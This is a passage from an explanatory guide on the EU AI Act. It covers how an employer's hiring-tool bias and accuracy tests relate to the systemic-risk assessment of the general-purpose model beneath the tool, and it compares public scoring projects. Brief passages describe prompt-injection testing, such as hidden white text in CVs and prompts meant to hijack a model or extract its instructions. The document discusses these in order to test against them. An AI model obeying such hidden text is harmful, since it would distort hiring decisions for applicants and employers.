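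Still, thousands of firms would then have to discover and work around the same fault separately. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares general-purpose models to engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle that uses them. The comparison works well for a prejudice that appears wherever customers use the model, but less well for harm that depends on the job, since the model company does not know which applicants a particular employer needs. *Civil society's urgent warning* argues that the duties of system providers do not excuse model providers from assessing the same risk. That seems right wherever the risk meets the definition of systemic risk.

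Hugging Face criticised the first draft's list of risks and repeated its concerns about the compulsory risks in the third draft. Some critics object to what the drafters kept as much as to their deletions.

### When a bias result becomes relevant

On the final text, a bias result from one product is a possible sign of systemic risk and needs further evidence before it counts as more. In the first round of tests, the hiring tool passed over 25% of the qualified applicants in group B, against 10% in group A. Someone who wants to use that result in the model's risk assessment would have to establish four things:

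| What to establish | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The model causes the bias | The same gap when a tester sends the CVs directly to the model, and in several tools with different instructions | Software firms and researchers |
| The bias spreads | The number and type of systems that use the model, and how many people they affect | The model company, in part |
| The harm is large | The size of the gap in each use, the number of people affected, and whether the same people lose out repeatedly | The model company and its customers together |
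| The risk depends on advanced capabilities | Comparisons with weaker models and with the methods that employers used before | The model company and researchers |

The hiring firm can begin by looking for the cause of the gap. If the gap disappears when the firm bypasses its own scoring code, the fault is in the product and other customers have no reason to worry. If the gap remains, the firm should try different instructions, and preferably different kinds of documents, before it attributes the gap to the model.

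Wide use of a model can change the kind of harm it causes as well as the amount. Suppose a qualified member of group B applies to five employers, each using a tool that has a 25% chance of rejecting them. If the tools make mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. If all five use the same model and make identical mistakes, the chance is 25%. Each employer's own test would give the same recall in both cases, so a researcher would have to run the same applicants through all five tools and check whether they reject the same people.

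The total number of people affected also matters. If tools with the same 15-point gap screened two million qualified applicants from that group in a year, they would recommend 300,000 fewer of them than they would without the gap. Such numbers would be strong evidence of significant impact, but the link with advanced capabilities would need separate evidence.

Unreliability needs the same treatment. A fault in the hiring tool's file reader that scrambles two-column CVs concerns one firm. But if the model itself misreads a common type of document, and hospitals, banks and electricity companies all depend on it, one fault could affect them all on the same day. The second draft of the Code called this danger a single point of failure. The final version refers more generally to major accidents and critical infrastructure.

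### Routes from an application to the model's assessment

Application test results can inform the assessment of a model under the Code in several ways, none of which requires the provider to present a product test as a systemic-risk evaluation.

#### Serious incidents

If an employer finds that the hiring tool has broken discrimination law, the software firm may have to report a serious incident to the national authority. A model company that has signed the Code must also report the breach to the AI Office if the model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly. The report is normally due within 15 days of the company learning about that involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. The company must report even if it had not identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

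The initial report covers the harm, the people affected and the chain of events. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them. The company must also investigate the incident to inform its systemic-risk assessment, so evidence from one product can affect the assessment of the whole model.

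A single breach is weak evidence of the scale of a problem, but the Code also requires the company to report related patterns from its monitoring, including near misses. Similar reports about five unrelated tools would be much better evidence of a fault in the model than five reports about one tool.

To find out about incidents, the company must tell downstream providers and users about any direct reporting channels it has. It must also check sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases.

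#### Monitoring after release

A signatory must keep gathering information about its model's capabilities, tendencies and effects while the model is on the market. Suitable methods include collecting user feedback, talking regularly with affected groups and supporting independent research. If the signatory sells its own products built on the model, it must also monitor how the model behaves in them. A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model therefore couldn't keep the tool's results entirely separate from what it knows about the model.

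The Code does not oblige an independent software firm to send its results to the model company, so their contract should cover the sharing of results. The firm can share error rates for each group without handing over anyone's ethnicity or CV. It should include the model version, the instructions given to the model and a description of the scoring code, because the model company needs them to tell whether the bias is likely to appear elsewhere.

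#### How customers build the model into systems

In its Model Report, a signatory must explain its assumptions about how customers will use the model and build it into systems. It must also keep a description of those systems, as far as it knows about them. This knowledge affects the tests because elicitation has to match customers' expected use. A material change in use can also require an updated report.

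A product's success can be direct evidence of what the model can do. Suppose the model found 15% of the security flaws in a set of programs in the model company's cyber evaluation. A customer then builds a software repair tool that lets the model run code and check its own work, and the tool finds 40% of the flaws in the same programs. The customer had a harmless purpose and was not testing for systemic risk, but its result shows that the company's evaluation underestimated the model. The company should repeat the evaluation with similar tools and reconsider whether its safeguards are still sufficient.

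## Using model evaluations as evidence about a high-risk system

The software firm might also want to use its supplier's test evidence. The model company has sent the AI Office a Model Report and published a system card with strong results. The model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, resists most hijacking attempts and scores well on a public bias benchmark. The firm's sales team wants to tell employers that the hiring tool runs on a model "evaluated under the EU AI Act", and an engineer asks whether these results could replace some of the firm's own tests.

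The supplier's model evaluations can replace very few of the tests of the high-risk system, for the same reasons that a product test can't measure systemic risk. The supplier tested the model rather than the system built on it, looked for different harms, and didn't include any job applicants. The slogan is also close to misleading, because the AI Office doesn't approve models before release.

### Where the supplier's results fall short

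#### Accuracy

A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still rank applicants by the length of their CVs. Refusal tests measure whether the model declines a task, but the firm needs to know how well it does the tasks it accepts.

Training a model to refuse can even cause errors in the tool. Anthropic has said that its filters block some harmless requests. Suppose a former laboratory assistant applies for an office job with a CV that mentions work on pathogens, and a filter stops the model from answering. The firm's scoring code then receives no answer and may record a zero. The firm should count refusals separately in its accuracy test and have the tool pass any refused CVs to a recruiter.

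Capability results are a little more relevant, since a model that handles hard reasoning tasks can probably read a CV. But the supplier's testers were trying to find the most the model could do, often by giving it tools and repeated attempts, while the hiring tool sends each CV to the model once. The supplier's score is therefore closer to an upper limit on the hiring tool's performance than to a prediction of it.

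#### Robustness and cybersecurity

The supplier's adversarial tests mostly concern users who want dangerous help. The hiring tool became less accurate when CVs had unfamiliar layouts, possibly because of a file reader that the supplier has never seen.

Tests of prompt injection are a closer match. In these tests, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, much as an applicant might hide white text in a CV. If the supplier says which kinds of hidden instruction worked, the firm can try those first. The success rate may differ in the firm's system, because the firm's instructions affect how the model treats text in a CV, and the file reader determines whether hidden text reaches the model.

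#### Fairness

A bias benchmark usually asks the model about invented people in short scenarios. It does not include the firm's instructions, which can also introduce bias. If the firm tells the model to deduct points for gaps in employment, even an unbiased model will mark down people who stopped work to raise children, most of whom are women.

The result also depends on the score above which the tool recommends someone. Suppose the model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. The average is 50 in group A and 48 in group B, although the two groups are equally well qualified. A difference of 2 points out of 100 would look minor in a model evaluation, but it has these effects in the tool:

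| Score needed for a recommendation | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 |

The same model passes the four-fifths rule at the lowest cut-off and fails it at the other two. The supplier doesn't know which cut-off the firm will use, so it could not have calculated the ratio even if it had tested the model on real applicants.

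### What the supplier must provide

The duties in Articles 53 and 25 give the firm a claim to information. Article 53 applies to the supplier because it provides a general-purpose model, and Article 25 applies because the firm is building that model into a high-risk system.

#### Documentation under Article 53

Under Article 53(1)(b), the supplier must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

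- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and the methods of distribution;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions and tools;
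- information on the training, testing and validation data, where applicable, including where they came from and how the supplier selected them.

Much of this is useful. For example, the firm can use the maximum input size to check whether a long CV will fit, and the description of the data may show that the model was trained on little German text. But the list doesn't include evaluation results. Those belong in the separate technical documentation under Annex XI, which the supplier gives to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission, a national authority that needs that documentation to supervise the hiring tool can ask the AI Office to request it.

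Annex XII sets only a minimum, so the firm can argue that it needs more information to comply with its duties. For example, the supplier should disclose a model's known tendency to misread tables. The supplier can still withhold information to protect its trade secrets, but the Act does not specify exactly how much.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty if they meet certain conditions, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A firm that builds its tool on a small open model may have to work out the model's limitations for itself.

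#### The written agreement under Article 25

Article 25(4) also requires the firm and its supplier to have a written agreement on information, access and other help. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added AI models to the supplied items that the paragraph covers, which removed any doubt that a model company must make such an agreement. They also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to the same fines as breaches of a provider's other duties. The wording covers "providers and operators", so the firm could probably be fined for having no agreement, as well as the supplier for refusing one.

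The paragraph leaves the terms to the parties. A small software firm that buys access on a large company's standard terms has little bargaining power, although the AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms. Article 25(2), on companies that turn another's AI system into a high-risk one, offers a useful starting point. The original provider must then normally supply:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
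- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The hiring firm could ask for the same three things in its contract. It should also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model or its filters, and for continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. Without that overlap, the firm would discover a problem only after employers had started using the changed tool.

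Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it does not yet apply to hiring tools, but Article 53 already applies to newly released models. A firm that starts testing in early 2027 can therefore rely on the Annex XII documentation but has to negotiate for anything else.

Even a generous agreement gives the firm only the means to test. The firm signs the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, and a contract does not excuse a failed accuracy test.

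### Public scores that refer to the Act

If the supplier provides too little, the firm may turn to public projects that score models against the Act. These scores are free and look official, and some seem to cover exactly what the firm has to prove.

#### COMPL-AI

In an early attempt to link the Act to model benchmarks, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI started from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, such as transparency and technical robustness (*COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). They searched the Act for legal requirements under each principle, turned these into technical requirements for language models, and chose existing benchmarks to measure them. They tagged each technical requirement by whether it applies to high-risk systems, to general-purpose models, or only to general-purpose models with systemic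 risk.

The researchers tagged some requirements as relevant to both high-risk systems and models with systemic risk. For robustness, they cited both Article 15 and the adversarial testing in Article 55. One of their tests added spelling mistakes to exam questions, changed the dialect or reworded the text, then measured how much the model's performance fell. They tested a related requirement, resistance to cyberattacks, with prompts that try to hijack a model or make it reveal its instructions. For fairness, they tested whether a model's judgement of a person's income depended on the person's sex, and whether its recommendations changed with the user's protected characteristics.

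They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, converted each result to a scale from 0 to 1 and took simple averages. The table shows four of the models. All 12 scored at least 0.99 on privacy and at least 0.96 on social and environmental well-being, so the table leaves those two columns out.

| Model | Overall | Robustness and safety | Transparency | Diversity and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
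| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness, and no model did well on fairness, where scores ran from 0.58 to 0.68. Guldimann and colleagues suggested that developers had focused on capabilities at the expense of other qualities, and found that the benchmarks for those qualities were often simplistic.

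The averages understate some differences between models. Mistral-7B's robustness score is less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's, but their overall scores differ by only 0.12. Every model scored almost full marks in two of the columns, and without those columns the gap would be 0.19. The near-perfect privacy scores were also poor evidence of privacy. Every model received full marks on the part about personal data because the available tests could not detect memorised data in any of them.

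For the hiring firm, the main problem is that the researchers measured high-risk requirements as well as they could on each model alone, without a file reader, scoring code or intended purpose. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness appropriate to a particular use, which a score of 0.83 on altered exam questions cannot establish. The researchers also found no usable way to measure explainability and derived no technical requirement for the model from the principle of human oversight. They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should read its results as legally binding.

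All 12 models tested with COMPL-AI are now old. The code is open source, so anyone can run it on a current model, and the researchers intended to add more benchmarks. A COMPL-AI score therefore needs to come with the version of both the model and the benchmark suite.

#### A framework that tests whole systems

A newer proposal, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), fixes part of the problem. It assesses a deployable system, including its prompts, tools, interfaces and safeguards. It scores the system on eight dimensions, including capability, robustness, fairness and oversight. Each result is converted to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), and the dimensions are reported separately so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on another.

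The framework tests systems, but the paper links parts of it to the rules for general-purpose models, such as Articles 53 and 55, and to the Code. A hiring firm would have to connect the results to Articles 10 and 15 itself.

Such a link shows that a test and a legal provision concern the same subject, which helps a provider organise its evidence and notice gaps. It doesn't show that a particular result is good enough. In the framework's default bands, any accuracy of 80% or more counts as "excellent". The hiring tool's 82.5% accuracy for group B would have counted as excellent in the first round of tests, when the tool did not select a quarter of the group's qualified applicants. Raza and colleagues allow for different thresholds in later versions and say the framework is not intended to replace a legal conformity assessment.

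#### The Systemic Risk Index

The third project concerns systemic risk alone. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public website that grades models on the Code's four compulsory risks. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the researchers do not count the original wording of an item towards the grade. They test each item under four variations: they reword it, make it more or less formal, frame the request differently, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place each item in an invented workplace, with a system prompt, documents and some pressure to finish the task. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer, two language models grade the responses. These two models agreed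 with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

Visitors to the site can choose between an average score and a worst-case score. The worst-case score counts only the model's least safe response to each item. The choice makes a large difference:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
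| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

These include the smallest and largest falls among the 18 models. Gemma and Llama have the same average score, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 14 points. A buyer who saw only the averages would think the two models equally safe.

Part of each fall occurs simply because a model must respond safely to all five versions of an item. If it responds safely to each version 90% of the time, independently, it responds safely to all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5), a fall of 31 points. A large fall therefore shows that a model is inconsistent, which matters if someone misusing it can keep rewording a request, but it is not evidence of a separate weakness.

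The hiring firm could use the same method by submitting every test CV in five layouts and counting the qualified applicants whom the tool passes over in at least one. These applicants' chances depend partly on formatting, and average recall would not show how many there are.

##### How the index treats capability

The site also lets visitors decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. The formula is:

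score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, and c is the model's result on a general capability index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The visitor sets w, the weight given to capability, between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the score equals s, and at w = 1 it depends only on how incapable the model is.

Suppose the hiring firm is choosing between two models. Model A has s = 80 and c = 60, so it is safer and more capable than model B, which has s = 60 and c = 30. At w = 0.5, model A scores √(80 × 40) ≈ 56.6, and model B scores √(60 × 70) ≈ 64.8.

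| Weight on capability (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 67.3 | 62.4 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 64.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 0.34. There is a case for a capability penalty when assessing systemic risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. But a firm that needs CVs read accurately is poorly served by it. At w = 0.5, the model with the higher grade behaves less safely in the tests and is probably worse at the job. Setting w to 0 removes the penalty, but the score still measures how the model handles harmful requests.

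People may not notice this. In a survey of 21 users, 20 gave high ratings to their understanding of what the score represents, but only 10 did so for what it does not represent. Emmerson and colleagues recruited whoever was available and asked them to rate their own understanding of the site without testing it, so actual understanding could be lower. The researchers also say that the index does not certify any model or company as safe or compliant.

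### Checking a result before reusing it

Some of a supplier's results are still worth using. Suppose the model company reports that its model extracted job titles and dates correctly from 98% of a set of office documents. That is close to something the hiring tool does, and before relying on it the firm should compare six things:

| Compare | Why a difference matters |
|---|---|
| Version | Several releases can count as one model under the Act, so a statement that "the model" did well may be true of a release that the firm does not use. |
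| System prompt and settings | The firm's instructions, the number of attempts and the filters all change the output. |
| Fine-tuning | Even a small amount of further training on CVs can change the model's behaviour. |
| Language | The best-known benchmarks are in English, and the tool also accepts CVs in German. |
| Population | Office documents come from people with jobs. Applicants include school-leavers, career changers and people with foreign degrees. |
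| Date | The supplier may have altered the model or its filters since the test, sometimes without changing the product's name. |

The Systemic Risk Index shows how much the second row can matter. When the researchers moved the test items into an invented workplace, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety score rose from 87 to 93, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 72 to 52. The workplace versions were meant to keep the same harm, but a human checker judged that about one in eight of those sampled had changed it, so the rewriting may explain some of the change in scores. Even so, a 20-point shift in either direction would make a supplier's figure almost useless to the firm.

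If everything matches, the firm can cite the result as supporting evidence. If something differs, it can repeat a sample of the supplier's test in its own tool. Suppose it runs 300 of the documents through its file reader and instructions, and the tool gets 15 wrong. At the supplier's error rate of 2%, the firm would have expected about six errors. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the firm should not use the supplier's 98% accuracy figure for its tool.

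A firm can act on a bad evaluation result even if the tested model differs somewhat from the one it uses, but it needs a closer match before relying on a good result. For example, if the supplier warns that an older version of the model confuses Polish and German qualifications, the firm should still test for that error. At worst the test wastes a day, whereas relying on an outdated good result could leave a fault in the product.

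The supplier's material fits most naturally in the part of the technical documentation where the firm describes how it uses another company's model. The firm must still test the finished tool for accuracy overall and by group, performance on altered CVs, and resistance to hidden instructions. It can leave out the tests for biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, because the Act makes the supplier responsible for them.

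### When one company makes both the model and the tool

If the model company launches a rival hiring tool, it needs no contract with a supplier, and its engineers can inspect the model's internals. A single authority, the AI Office, supervises both products. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A hiring tool inside a large professional network could therefore come under the AI Office even if another company made its model.

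This supervision began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The accuracy and bias requirements for hiring tools start sixteen months later, so the AI Office cannot yet enforce them.

The national authority still supervises an employer outside the group. If that authority suspects that the tool itself breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act.

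#### What the company can share

The Model Report and the hiring tool's technical documentation can share the description of the model's architecture and training data, the version history, the security measures and the list of known faults. The hiring team can also use the model team's testing software and ask for access that an outside customer would never get.

The AI Office can probably combine information as well. Under the amended Act, it may use what it collects about such a system only for the purposes of the Act, but those purposes include supervising models. The Office could therefore ask questions about the Model Report after a bad result for the hiring tool. The recitals set a stricter rule for the EU's separate law on large online platforms. Authorities need the company's agreement before they use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other.

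The company should therefore expect officials to notice contradictions. If one department assumes in the Model Report that customers rarely use the model to make decisions about people, while another advertises a tool that ranks applicants, the company needs to correct either the report or the advertising.

#### What it must keep separate

The two procedures stay separate under a single supervisor. The hiring tool needs its own thresholds, test results, conformity assessment and declaration, and the model needs its systemic-risk assessment. The hiring tool goes through internal control like any other, so the AI Office does not check it before sale.

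Test data need particular care when one company makes both the model and the hiring tool, because a well-meaning employee might add the final test CVs to the model's next training run. The model could then recall the right answers, and the accuracy test would no longer measure how the tool treats new applicants. An independent software firm can keep its test CVs out of the supplier's training data by contract and by technical means.

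The ban on sharing data on ethnicity, religion or health with other parties can also apply inside a corporate group. If one subsidiary makes the model and another makes the tool, they are probably separate parties under that rule, even though the AI Office supervises them together. Within a single company, the model team would still need to justify its own use of the data as strictly necessary.

If the tool unlawfully discriminates, the company may have to send the AI Office two incident reports, one about the tool and one about the model. The AI Office passes the relevant information from the tool report to the authority in the company's home country. In that report, the hiring team can explain which applicants the tool rejected and how the company has corrected the tool. The model team has to find out whether the same fault affects other products that use the model.
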